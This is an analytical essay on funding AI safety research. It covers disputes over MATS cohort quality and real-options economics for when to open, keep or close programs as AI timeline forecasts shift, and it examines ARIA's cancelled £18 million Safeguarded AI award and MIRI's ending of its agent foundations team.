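This alarmed the critic, who thought the typical MATS participant had obviously become worse over the last few cohorts. He claimed that half the participants couldn't really explain, by the end of a program, why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd said this was incorrect and gave figures. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. It accepted all the mentors who applied for summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2026. Kidd also said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding test scores had consistently risen, though he had no charts ready.

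Lower acceptance rates don't prove that entrants are better. The critic pointed out that growing competition from people who have learned to look good, which was his worry, would also lower acceptance rates. The benefit of choosing more strictly depends on how well the selection test measures ability. As a rough calculation, if ability follows a bell curve and MATS measures it perfectly, choosing the top 4.3% instead of the top 33% raises the average entrant's ability by about one standard deviation. If the test has a correlation of only 0.2 with ability, the gain is a fifth of that, and a slightly weaker pool of applicants would cancel it.

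Mentors' ratings could be better evidence, but the mentors changed too. The critic suspected that newer mentors are happy with participants because they mostly want machine learning skill and get it. Kidd agreed that MATS had moved from theoretical toward empirical research, and that participants now probably spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy. He thinks this change is good. The two sides may therefore be describing the same people but disagreeing about what makes a good AI safety researcher.

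Other comments partly supported each side. Someone who had attended the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had slipped slightly, with fewer outstanding people in the later one but also fewer very weak ones. Most of the later cohort were seriously worried about AI, although a few seemed never to have thought about it. Another commenter accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems, then confirmed that he meant two people and called MATS the best-run organization he had come across.

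One former recruiter raised a different danger, that recruits may go on to make AI more capable. This person's clearest effect on anyone at workshops between 2018 and 2020 was to lead a participant to leave an unrelated job for such work at OpenAI. A program that loses recruits this way could have returns that rise with size and still do harm.

Dilution probably depends more on how fast a field grows than on how large it is, because newcomers learn a field's standards from the people already there. If nobody leaves, a field growing by 25% a year always has 36% of its members in their first two years. That share would be 44% at the low end of Kidd's target, which doesn't sound dangerous, but 68% at the high end, where most people would be learning from others who had only just arrived.

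### What data would separate these views

Counts of staff and papers can't show whether Kidd or his critic is right. Staff are an input, so counting them doesn't measure returns. Papers are an output, but both would expect a larger field to produce more of them. On Rescher's account, ordinary papers can multiply while important discoveries keep arriving at the same rate. The counts also change when researchers start describing their existing work as AI safety.

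A panel of experts could grade a random sample of results from each year, without seeing dates or authors. If total effort grows by 21% a year, as the staff of technical organizations did, yearly progress would stay constant under the logarithmic rule. After five years, it would be 1.6 times as high under a square-root rule and 2.6 times as high under constant returns. A larger increase would suggest increasing returns. These differences are large enough to detect even with quite noisy grades.

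The effect of the field's growth is hard to isolate because AI tools have also made each researcher faster, and better models have given them more to study. Comparing branches of the field that grew at different speeds in the same years would partly correct for this, though funders may have expanded the branches that were already doing well.

To help resolve the dispute about MATS, the same mentors could grade anonymized work from early and late cohorts, and separately test whether participants understand the arguments about risk. MATS could also admit some borderline applicants by lottery, then follow the lottery's winners and losers for five years to see what the training itself adds. Less formally, Kidd's critic proposed a bet on how seven recent organizations that Kidd admires would turn out after five years, with a few trusted outsiders as judges.

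Neither approach would reveal *k*, because nobody can repeat the transition to transformative AI with twice the effort. Smaller experiments might give a rough idea. Researchers could defend copies of the same model for different lengths of time, from one to twenty weeks, let attackers try to break each one, and plot the log-odds that the defense holds against the logarithm of the time spent. The slope would be *k* for that problem.

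## When should a program be opened, kept or closed as timeline evidence arrives?

A funder has to pay a restart cost to reopen a closed program, so it should require stronger evidence to reopen one than to keep an open program running.

Suppose a program that helps only if timelines are long costs $2 million a year to run and $6 million to restart after a closure. If timelines are long, the funder values its benefits at $5 million a year. Let *q* be the probability of long timelines, and suppose the funder plans four years ahead. Each year of running the program is then worth 5*q* − 2 million dollars on average, after running costs. The funder should close an open program only if that figure is negative, which means *q* is below 0.4. It should reopen a closed one only if 4(5*q* − 2) is greater than 6, which means *q* is above 0.7. Between 0.4 and 0.7, it should leave the program as it is,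 whether open or closed.

At *q* = 0.55, for example, keeping the program open is worth $3 million over the four years, while reopening it would lose $3 million. Two funders with the same forecasts can therefore both be right when one keeps its program open and the other leaves its program closed, so the programs a funder runs are not a reliable guide to its timelines.

The reopening threshold also rises as the funder has less time left. It is 0.52 with ten years left, 0.7 with four and 1 with two. At a threshold of 1, reopening only breaks even if long timelines are certain. A closure therefore gets harder to reverse each year, even if the restart cost stays the same.

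### Why uncertainty widens the band

These thresholds assume that the funder will learn nothing more. Suppose instead that *q* is now 0.35 and that news over the next year is equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.2. Running the program for that year loses $250,000 on average. If *q* then rises to 0.55, the remaining three years are worth $2.25 million. If it falls to 0.15, the funder closes the program and loses nothing more. Keeping the program open is therefore worth $875,000 on average, even though *q* is below 0.4. A funder that had closed the program would gain nothing from the good news, because $2.25 million doesn't cover the restart cost.

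| Change in *q* expected next year | Close below | Reopen above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Up or down by 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Up or down by 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.76 |

The reopening threshold rises only when news is expected to change *q* a lot, because waiting to reopen uses up one of the four years and a small change in *q* isn't worth losing a year.

*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) analyzes the general version of this problem for a firm that can pay to enter a market and pay again to leave, while the price of its product follows a random walk. Because an idle firm can later enter and an active one can later leave, the value of being in either state depends on the value of being in the other. The best policy is a pair of trigger prices. The firm enters only when the price is higher than its running cost plus the interest on the entry cost, and leaves only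 when the price is lower than its running cost minus the interest on the exit cost. Between the triggers it stays as it is, so whether it is active depends on past prices as well as today's, which economists call hysteresis.

Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, derives the triggers by writing down what the firm is worth under any pair of them. Let *R* and *L* be the present value of selling forever, starting from the entry trigger and the exit trigger. Let *C* be the present value of paying the running cost forever, and let *K* and *X* be the costs of entering and leaving. An idle firm at the exit trigger has a value *W*, where

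*W* = *u*[*R* − *C* − *K* + *d*(*C* − *L* − *X* + *W*)].

Here *u* is the average present value of a dollar that arrives when the price first climbs to the entry trigger, and *d* is the same for the fall back to the exit trigger. When the firm enters, it gains *R* and takes on the costs *C* and *K*. When it leaves, it saves *C*, gives up *L*, pays *X*, and returns to its starting position, worth *W*. A firm that starts idle at a fixed price below the exit trigger is worth *W* times the average present value of a dollar that arrives when the price first climbs to that trigger. The best pair of triggers maximizes this product.

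In Sødal's numerical example, running costs are 20 a year, the interest rate is 5%, and the price has no trend. With switching costs of 144 each way, a firm that ignored future price changes would enter at a price of 27.2 and leave at 12.8. The best entry and exit prices are further apart than these.

| Cost of each switch | Price volatility per year | Leave below | Enter above |
|---|---|---|---|
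| 144 | 5% | 10.94 | 31.85 |
| 144 | 20% | 7.46 | 48.82 |
| 1 | 5% | 18.88 | 21.21 |

Quadrupling the volatility roughly doubles the width of the band, because large price changes arrive sooner and waiting for one costs less. A dollar received when the price first doubles is worth less than a cent today at 5% volatility, but 22 cents at 20% volatility.

The last row suggests that a program should not follow every forecast, even if it is cheap to restart. With switching costs of 1, a firm that ignored future changes would enter at 20.05 and leave at 19.95. The best band between entry and exit is 23 times as wide. Dixit also found substantial hysteresis with small sunk costs.

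In Sødal's example, missing the exact entry and exit triggers costs the firm relatively little when volatility is high. When volatility is low and switching is expensive, the entry trigger matters much more than the exit trigger, because the firm rarely leaves once it has entered.

Real firms do seem slow both to invest and to close. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, notes that they invest only once prices are well above long-run average cost, and that they stay in business through long periods of losses. His theory explains how this can be rational, but managers who can't admit a mistake would also keep a losing business open. A funder that keeps a program open below the break-even probability should be able to name the news that would make the program worthwhile again.

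### Mothballing

The economists Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty*, add the option of mothballing, in which a firm stops production but pays for upkeep so it can restart more cheaply. Martin and Brandão, in *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, apply this model to large deepwater oil drillships, almost half of which were idle after oil prices collapsed in 2014.

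A new drillship cost about $347 million, and running one cost $125,000 a day. An owner could mothball a ship for $2 million, after which upkeep cost $15,000 a day and reactivation $60 million. Scrapping a mothballed ship brought in about $31 million. With the volatility that Martin and Brandão estimated, about 36% a year, the best policy has four thresholds:

| Decision | Daily revenue |
|---|---|
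| Build a new ship | Above $384,000 |
| Reactivate a mothballed ship | Above $203,000 |
| Mothball a working ship | Below $69,000 |
| Scrap a mothballed ship | Below $61,000 |

In late 2018 the average ship earned about $114,000 a day, after allowing for idle time. At that rate a working ship lost $11,000 a day, but its owner was still better off keeping it working. The owner of a mothballed ship was better off leaving it mothballed, and nobody should have built a new one.

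Mothballing a ship was better than scrapping it immediately only if upkeep cost less than about $7 million a year, reactivation cost less than about $85 million, and price volatility was above roughly 30%. When prices were less volatile, an owner who stopped using a ship was too unlikely to want it again to justify mothballing it. The equivalent for a research program is to keep some core capacity, which makes sense only if the capacity is cheap to keep, makes restarting much cheaper, and would be useful in a future that the funder may well come to expect again.

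### Where research programs differ from firms

Unlike a shipowner, who can look up today's rates, a funder has to infer *q* from forecasts that define advanced AI differently. Most of these forecasts moved to later dates during 2025 and to earlier dates during 2026. A change in the published forecasts therefore only partly reflects new knowledge.

A well-calibrated funder can expect to change its mind only so much. On average, the squares of its future changes in *q* add up to no more than *q*(1 − *q*). Starting from 0.5, the limit is 0.25, which allows about six changes of 0.2. A funder that moves by 0.2 every quarter will normally reach that limit in eighteen months. If it keeps making changes that large, it is probably reacting to noise and should move only part of the way toward each new forecast. A drillship's day rate has no such limit, so Dixit's model can exaggerate the gain from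 waiting.

Whether news lasts also matters. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* examines a wider range of random processes than Dixit's and finds that greater volatility doesn't always have the same effect on the width of the band. When shocks are more persistent, well-established firms are more likely to leave. For a funder, a finding that will still hold in two years is a better reason to close a program than a shift in forecasts that next quarter's update may reverse.

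Dixit's firm also has unlimited time to recover its entry cost, whereas transformative AI may arrive before a funder recovers the cost of a restart. In the four-year example, a funder that waits a year before reopening needs *q* to be above 0.8 instead of 0.7. If former staff have taken other jobs and the restart cost has risen to $7 million, *q* must be above 0.87. Toby Ord doubts that waiting will settle the question, because he expects the uncertainty about timelines to last until transformative AI has almost arrived, when only crude responses will be possible.

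Waiting also has a downside when a program is already open. If timelines turn out to be short, keeping a long-timeline program open will have diverted money from other safety work during the last few years when that work could have helped. A firm that waits too long loses some profit but can usually borrow to take the next opportunity, whereas a funder can't recover the lost years. The chance of good news justifies keeping a program open somewhat below the break-even probability, but a funder should set a lower limit in advance, because otherwise it can always find a reason to wait for one more forecast.

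### Programs that take years to pay off

So far *q* has been the probability of a single scenario. With many possible arrival dates, *q* becomes the probability that transformative AI arrives after a program has delivered its benefits, so it differs between programs. Under the same forecast, a three-month course can be above its threshold while a ten-year doctoral program is below its own.

In Ord's example, a book takes about five years to have an effect, which includes planning it, finding a publisher, writing it, waiting for publication and waiting for readers to act on it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if there were no deadline. He once thought it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he overestimated the strength of that argument.

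The result depends on the forecast. Ord's median year is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, so under his forecast a ten-year program keeps somewhat more than half its value. Someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance within five years would halve the book's value. The AI Futures Project's range for Top-Expert-Dominating AI implies a 35 to 65% chance that it won't arrive before 2028, when the book would still be more than three years from completion. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, even a program that produces its results in 2039 keeps about 80% of its value.

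Rebuilding takes time as well as money. If the program in the four-year example spends its first year after reopening on hiring and training, the funder pays four years of running costs for only three years of benefit. Reopening is then worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.93, rather than 0.7. Economic models of such delays are easy to get wrong. Sødal reports an error that affected every numerical result in a 1996 paper on investment lags by Bar-Ilan and Strange, and argues that some of their conclusions need to change.

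### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines, spreading their probability over many years, rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them have broad distributions themselves. When Ord wrote, even Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project saw a 10% chance that AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive within about a year, and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. His forecasts have moved earlier since then.

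A broad distribution over when transformative AI will arrive changes which programs a funder should support. Ord expects that if it arrives in 2028, the world will be much like today's, probably with the same leading companies and the same American president. By 2035, other companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment caused by AI may have changed what voters will accept. A program for long timelines should therefore depend less on today's companies and officials, and may include ideas that have no chance now.

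The extra years also allow work to grow. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord thinks they have done thousands of times as much good as he could have done alone. He also points to AI governance, a field that Allan Dafoe was trying to found about ten years ago and that now employs hundreds of people. Both are successes that Ord knows well, so they show how large the eventual benefits can be but not how often work succeeds like this.

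Ord also discounts slow work because AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which he thinks sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late. A rough calculation supports him. If the field keeps growing by 21% a year, it will be 2.6 times as large in five years, and under the logarithmic rule the same contribution will then do 39% as much good. The book also has only an 80% chance of being in time, which lowers its expected value to 31%. To be worth as much as work that pays off today, it would have to achieve more than three times as much. Ord notes that someone's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best after these discounts about half the time.

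He recommends that governments, universities and civil society do more to prepare for early arrival. He thinks people who already work on the transition to advanced AI may focus on early arrival too much, but he isn't sure because nobody has a full picture of what they are doing. One reader disputed the second point, arguing that much research on problems other than alignment assumes long timelines without asking how anyone would solve those problems if timelines are short.

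### The case for acting on short timelines

Another critic of Ord accepts that timelines are broad but thinks most people should still focus on the short end. The critic gives full automation of AI research and development about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. If AI arrives that soon, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each one matters more. It is also easier to design useful work for a world that has hardly changed. The critic also thinks short timelines are more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce.

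The greater danger under short timelines is only a weak reason to focus on them. On a logistic success curve, extra effort adds most when the chance of success is near 50%. If safety has a 60% chance of success under short timelines and 95% under long ones, a small amount of extra effort raises the chance about five times as much in the short case. If the chances are 5% and 50%, the same effort raises it about five times as much in the long case. Someone who thinks safety is very unlikely to succeed under short timelines therefore has a reason to prepare for long ones.

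The critic also thinks that short-timeline work transfers better. An engineer who learns to test today's models will still have useful skills in ten years, and the team may still exist, whereas a theory that takes ten years to develop may be no use if there are only two. This seems right for skills and organizations but less so for results, since a method designed for the weaknesses of a 2026 model may not apply to whatever replaces it.

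A related argument is that short-timeline work should come first, because it has to happen now if timelines are short, while long-timeline work can wait if they are long. Switching from short-timeline to long-timeline work should also be easier than the reverse, because anyone who learns that timelines are long still has years to switch.

Waiting works for tasks that a funder can postpone and then do at the same speed. Suppose AI arrives in twelve years and a program needs ten years in sequence, because students must finish their training before they can supervise others. The program can start two years late and still finish by the time AI arrives, but with a three-year delay it will finish too late, and extra money won't help if each stage depends on the one before. International agreements may have the same problem, since governments often need to build trust through small commitments before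 they make large ones.

If a movement or research field would grow by 10 to 25% a year, starting three years late leaves it 25 to 49% smaller on any later date, because growth compounds. Closing a running program now and reopening it later also means paying the restart cost. The "short first, long later" argument is therefore a better reason to delay opening a long-timeline program than to close one.

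### Whether short timelines really offer more leverage

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) is a paper by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. It disputes the claim that work aimed at short timelines does more good if those timelines turn out to be right. The paper compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

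It divides useful work into two kinds. The first reduces the risk that AI takes over, and its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The second makes that future better, for instance by preventing a small group from seizing power with AI, and its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens. Preventing a takeover is worth less if a few people then seize control anyway, but people who say that short timelines offer more leverage usually consider only how much risk they could remove.

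To estimate how good the future would be without a takeover, Taylor and MacAskill each multiplied their probabilities of avoiding several other failures, including extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, leaders with bad values, and a failure to reflect on or combine values well.

| Year AI automates its own research | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
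| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The future is 29% more valuable in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's estimates, and 54% more valuable on MacAskill's. Someone who wants to prevent a takeover therefore has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could remove at least that much more risk there. The 2027 figures are lower mainly because a fast transition makes it easier for a few people to take control. The 2045 figures are lower mainly because the authors expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then. (Taylor's probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but this doesn't change the order.)

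Forethought acknowledges that these numbers are guesses, and that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. It cares more about the argument that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what happens afterward. That argument holds even if the numbers are wrong, but it doesn't settle which scenario has the most leverage.

Their advice also depends on who is acting. Experienced researchers who can start immediately may well remove enough extra risk under short timelines to justify focusing on those scenarios. They think funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because money is hard to spend well when there is no time to train staff or build organizations. People who want to improve the future beyond preventing a takeover should consider even later dates, because their work benefits from a higher chance that no takeover happens.

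The dispute over leverage can matter as much to a funder as the forecasts do. The $2 million annual cost in the four-year example represents the good the same money could do elsewhere. If short-timeline work is 50% more effective than the funder assumed, the program in effect costs $3 million a year to run and $9 million to restart. The funder should close it when *q* is below 0.6 instead of 0.4, and should never reopen it within the four years, even if long timelines become certain. A funder at *q* = 0.5 could therefore go from keeping the program to closing it without changing its timelines.

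Forethought's advice to researchers can also undermine its advice to funders. A ten-year theory program needs experienced people to supervise its students, and they may be the ones who should work on short timelines now. If they leave, the program can fall below its minimum viable scale even if it is still funded.

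## What happened when AI safety programs were cancelled or closed?

In 2024 and 2025, two organizations closed or cancelled AI safety research programs partly because AI was advancing faster than they had expected. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) parted with a theory team that had worked there for years. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government created to fund ambitious research, cancelled an £18 million award before choosing a recipient. ARIA could justify its decision with weaker evidence than MIRI needed, because its program had not yet started.

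### ARIA's £18 million award

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program has £59 million to find out whether mathematics can guarantee that an AI system is safe in a particular job. For an AI system that helps run a power grid, for example, experts would write a mathematical model of the grid and set a limit on the probability of a blackout. The AI would then have to supply a plan and a proof that the plan stays within that limit in the model. Much simpler software would check the proof, so the operators wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote it, though the guarantee would still depend on the model being accurate.

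ARIA originally divided the work into three parts. One group of teams would build software for writing mathematical models and checking proofs, and another would apply it in industries such as energy and transport. A machine-learning organization would adapt frontier models (the most capable AI models available) to help write the mathematical models, find the proofs and train the controllers. ARIA set aside £18 million for this organization, 31% of the program's budget.

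ARIA intended to give all the money to one body, as its *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) had already indicated in August 2024. Its April 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), explains why. If the work succeeded, other people could misuse the results, so ARIA wanted a British nonprofit with excellent cybersecurity and a board that would put the public interest first. It barred for-profit companies and universities from running the work directly because it didn't expect them to meet its standards.

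These conditions made the award hard to shrink. A team with a third of the money would probably have needed nearly the same board, lawyers and security. ARIA's June 2025 call for full proposals allowed applicants up to 40 pages to describe how they would set up and govern the organization, and up to 10 for the research. They also had to show that other funders would add at least £3.6 million if they won.

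ARIA split the selection into two phases to reduce the risk of such a large award. In the first, it planned to spend £1 million on up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time people, to write full proposals over three and a half months. In the second, it would choose one organization to work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Applications were due on October 1, 2025, and ARIA warned that it might fund nobody.

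It stopped the selection close to that deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on November 28, program director David Dalrymple recalls telling two colleagues that he would more likely than not reject every team. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked why they didn't stop right away. Dalrymple hadn't realized they could, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

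Dalrymple's reason was that he now expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary capabilities soon without ARIA's help, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete had also exceeded expectations, and he stressed that he was responding to a trend across four or five models. METR's data confirmed an impression he already had, but METR had measured software work. It was Dalrymple's own judgment that the progress would extend to modelling power grids and producing proofs of safety.

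ARIA had considered this possibility earlier. In its April call, it told applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do, then predict how those measurements would change over two years through their own work and through general AI progress. Applicants who expected most of the improvement to come from general progress had a weak case for an award.

### What ARIA spent and what it avoided

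ARIA budgeted £1 million for the first phase and later said that it had funded "a handful of teams", so it probably spent about that much or a little less. That is roughly 5% of the combined cost of both phases, had they gone ahead. If ARIA had reached the same conclusion a year later, the new organization would already have recruited staff and built secure systems, and most of the money spent on them could not have been recovered.

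A £1 million phase that delays an £18 million decision pays for itself if there is at least a 6% chance that the award will turn out to be worthless in the meantime. But the news that changed Dalrymple's mind came from AI companies and METR, not from the teams, so ARIA could have learned it for free by waiting. The £1 million did mean that if AI progress had slowed in 2025, ARIA would have had several prepared teams to choose from and could have started on time.

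The cancellation wasted some of the applicants' time. Teams could apply for the second phase without funding from the first, and those that did might have spent the summer writing a long proposal and asking other funders for pledges. ARIA had warned them this could happen, and waiting until December to reject everyone would have wasted more of their time. Still, good teams may be less willing to enter its next competition of this kind.

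### Where the money went

The cancellation didn't save the government any money. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the program's revised plan, Nora Ammann explains that ARIA moved the £18 million to the software for writing models and checking proofs. ARIA made this change because the software becomes more useful as frontier models improve and AI agents produce far more code and proofs than people can check by hand. A separate machine-learning team becomes less useful, because its work competes with those models.

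Dalrymple also wanted results sooner. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, published before the calls, had described the agency's focus as research that might open up new approaches to safety in 3 to 10 years. By November 2025 he preferred computer security to physical industries, partly because computer security researchers find out much faster whether something works.

ARIA then changed the program's application areas as well. Its program page says it dropped a planned second call for work in physical industries and turned to cybersecurity. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well. ARIA said it made this change partly because it had planned for a world where companies might not make dangerous AI openly available, which no longer seemed realistic. Ammann adds that governments had become less likely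 to agree in time to require proofs before anyone uses powerful AI. Faster progress was therefore only part of the reason for redesigning the program.

The new awards are £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds secure software, about a seventh to a fifth of the cancelled award, according to a grant notice, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). Since September 2026, ARIA has accepted applications continuously and reviewed them every quarter, and the teams it funds will work in eight-week cycles. ARIA can now respond to news about AI by funding one more or one fewer team, which it couldn't do with a single £18 million organization.

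Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, became its director in 2026, and Dalrymple became an adviser. By May, ARIA had committed all the money for software tools but still had some left for applications. The program is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The cancellation also left a gap in the surviving part of the program. Under the 2025 plan, the machine-learning organization would have approved the software's requirements in May 2026 and taken over its maintenance in August or September 2027. Somebody else now has to maintain the software, and Ammann lists this among the program's open questions. A funder that cancels one part of a program should check how the other parts depend on it.

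A more basic objection to ARIA's reasoning is that frontier models may supply the capabilities, but not a public-interest organization that decides which results are safe to release and shares safety information with other countries. ARIA had considered this important enough to fill most of the application. The new plan answers the objection only partly, by keeping a group of social scientists who study how to govern the tools. The plan also relies more on AI systems that ARIA doesn't control, and Ammann says the team is still watching whether to assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

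By May 2026, Ammann could point to an AI model that had rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific program on its own, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. This supports Dalrymple's forecast about programming, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can describe a real power grid accurately enough for a proof based on that description to be meaningful.

### How MIRI's theory team ended

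Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason, make decisions and keep its goals, including when it reasons about itself. MIRI made this its main focus in 2013, then shifted its main effort in 2017 to research that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, judged that the newer effort had "largely failed". For the next two years MIRI looked for a better plan and supported both kinds of research on a smaller scale, so the theorists had kept their jobs through one change of strategy.

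In 2023, MIRI turned to public communication and said that technical research would continue but was no longer its top priority. In early 2024, it explained that its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the technical problem in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. The public and politicians had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. It thought this was very unlikely to work, but better than any other plan it knew of.

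At that point, MIRI presented the change as a shift in emphasis. It planned to continue its alignment research and even expand the research team. In April 2024, MIRI said it was still supporting various technical programs. Two months later, it announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up the team and backed it within MIRI. As AI advanced, they became increasingly doubtful that this type of work would produce significant results in time, and they turned to other priorities. MIRI's senior leaders considered giving the team a different research focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, like AI Impacts. They decided that parting ways made the most sense, but the announcement doesn't explain why they rejected the alternatives.

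Lack of money probably wasn't the reason. At the end of 2024, MIRI had just over two years of reserves, more than it typically had when it ran fundraisers, and it cancelled the one it had planned for that year. Its budget no longer included the team's salaries by then, but it could probably have afforded to keep a few theorists.

### Timelines or tractability?

MIRI's explanation combines two beliefs, that little time was left and that the research was unlikely to succeed. In a fall 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. If the theory needed nine more years, that forecast would give it a 50% chance of being ready in time, which would halve the team's value. Unless Soares and Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than their colleagues did, most of their pessimism must have been about how much progress the research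 could make in the time it had.

A reader of the announcement asked why MIRI would stop supporting research on problems that somebody has to solve before the halt ends, since the purpose of a halt is to use the extra time. A member of MIRI's staff replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations. He thought it was good that the research existed. If shortage of time had been the main objection, the prospect of a long halt should have made agent foundations more attractive.

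Another belief helps explain why it didn't. Soares and Yudkowsky both thought that people at their current level of intelligence shouldn't try to align AI smarter than themselves. They wanted humanity to find ways to enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to smarter successors, so in their view even a halt of several decades would not have restored the case for the team. The reader answered that those successors would benefit from as much earlier work as possible. That depends on how quickly the successors could redo the work, and nobody has evidence about that.

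Another critic argued that the goal should be to maximize the length of any delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment. On this view, a delay without alignment research achieves nothing, and if both factors were proportional to spending, the best plan would be to split the money equally between them. This is a good argument against a whole field funding only advocacy, but it is weaker against MIRI, which could specialize in advocacy because other organizations work on alignment.

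One MIRI member also recorded a dissent alongside the new strategy, arguing that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. The member wanted it to use its experience in agent foundations to help regulators develop safety standards. An outside critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research. A supporter of the change asked whether staff recruited for technical ability could do policy work at all, which suggests that experience built up for one program may not transfer to the next.

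Outsiders can't easily judge whether MIRI was right about tractability. After the June announcement, one reader asked for a postmortem on the team's work. When MIRI raised money in 2025, another asked for a list of its outputs and its budget for the last several years, because they believed MIRI had deliberately kept most of its research private in case it was dangerous. The people who decided whether to continue the research were therefore also the ones who knew it best.

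### What happened to agent foundations research

The closure began to take up research time months before it happened. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski, a member of the team, writes that much of his research time in the first half of the year went to the decision process, and later to applying for grants and jobs. By August he had been without a job for a little over a month and had found no funding. He went back to research and opened an account where readers could pay for his work directly, though he didn't expect it to become his main income.

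The team lost its institution but mostly kept its interest in the subject. One supporter had drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that this research should be kept ready for a time when AI could help with it. After talking to the team, he decided that the researchers would be better off in their own organization, where they could raise money, set the agenda and control the budget without depending on leaders who had lost hope in the work. He spent several weeks helping them look for a fiscal sponsor.

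They didn't re-form as a team that summer. The same supporter said that an arrangement would probably work out for most of the individuals, but that they hadn't settled on a leader or a shared agenda. He expected an umbrella organization to host them separately at first. Another commenter thought this was the right way to start, because pushing theorists toward a common agenda might keep them from pursuing their most promising ideas.

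Others saw advantages in the split. Advocacy and mathematics need different skills. MIRI could now take more controversial positions without affecting the theorists, and the theorists could apply to funders who disliked MIRI's politics. These benefits depended on someone being willing to fund the mathematics.

ARIA was one such funder for closely related work. Its June 2026 list of funded projects includes 22 on the theory behind its software. Most come from university researchers in logic and computer science, but one, on learning-theoretic AI safety, is led by Vanessa Kosoy, the theorist whose salary comes through ALTER. In 2024 ALTER welcomed ARIA's new funding and announced that it would separate this kind of mathematics more fully from its own work, but ARIA's 2026 list still places Kosoy at ALTER. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning organization because AI was advancing quickly, but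 it continued to fund theory that may take years to be useful.

Neither Garrabrant nor Demski leads a project on ARIA's list, and Kosoy's small group is not a successor to MIRI's team. A count of organizations can easily miss people who work alone, so it is a poor guide to how much agent foundations research continues. If all the former members of MIRI's team kept working but stopped meeting, the headcount would not change, but their research might suffer.

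### How the two closures compare

| | ARIA's machine-learning organization | MIRI's Agent Foundations team |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the award, so before most of the fixed cost | After years of work |
| Sunk cost | About £1 million, plus staff and applicants' time | Years of salaries and training, plus research time lost during the decision |
| What survived | The £18 million, the software teams and existing application projects | The team's published work, and researchers continuing on their own |
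| Belief behind the choice | AI companies would soon supply the capabilities | The research was unlikely to succeed in the time left |
| Was reweighting available? | Within the wider program, but hardly within the award | Probably, since MIRI had large reserves and considered two ways to keep the team |

Both organizations responded to rapid AI progress, but ARIA expected the results to arrive soon without its help, whereas MIRI expected them not to arrive in time even with its help. A funder who hears that short timelines count against a program should ask which reason applies. If the work has become redundant, its budget should probably go to something that better AI makes more valuable, as ARIA's did. Work that is merely too slow could become worthwhile again with extra time or AI research assistants.

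ARIA's case is closer to the model in which fixed costs force an all-or-nothing choice, because its conditions made a half-sized organization impractical. MIRI's leaders had reason to drop agent foundations research entirely even without fixed costs, because they valued an extra dollar of it less than an extra dollar of advocacy, possibly from the first dollar onward. The team may still have had a fixed cost in management time, since leaders must supervise a program and defend it to donors even after they lose faith in it. Fiscal sponsorship would have removed much of that burden, so MIRI's decision to reject it is the hardest part to explain by cost alone.

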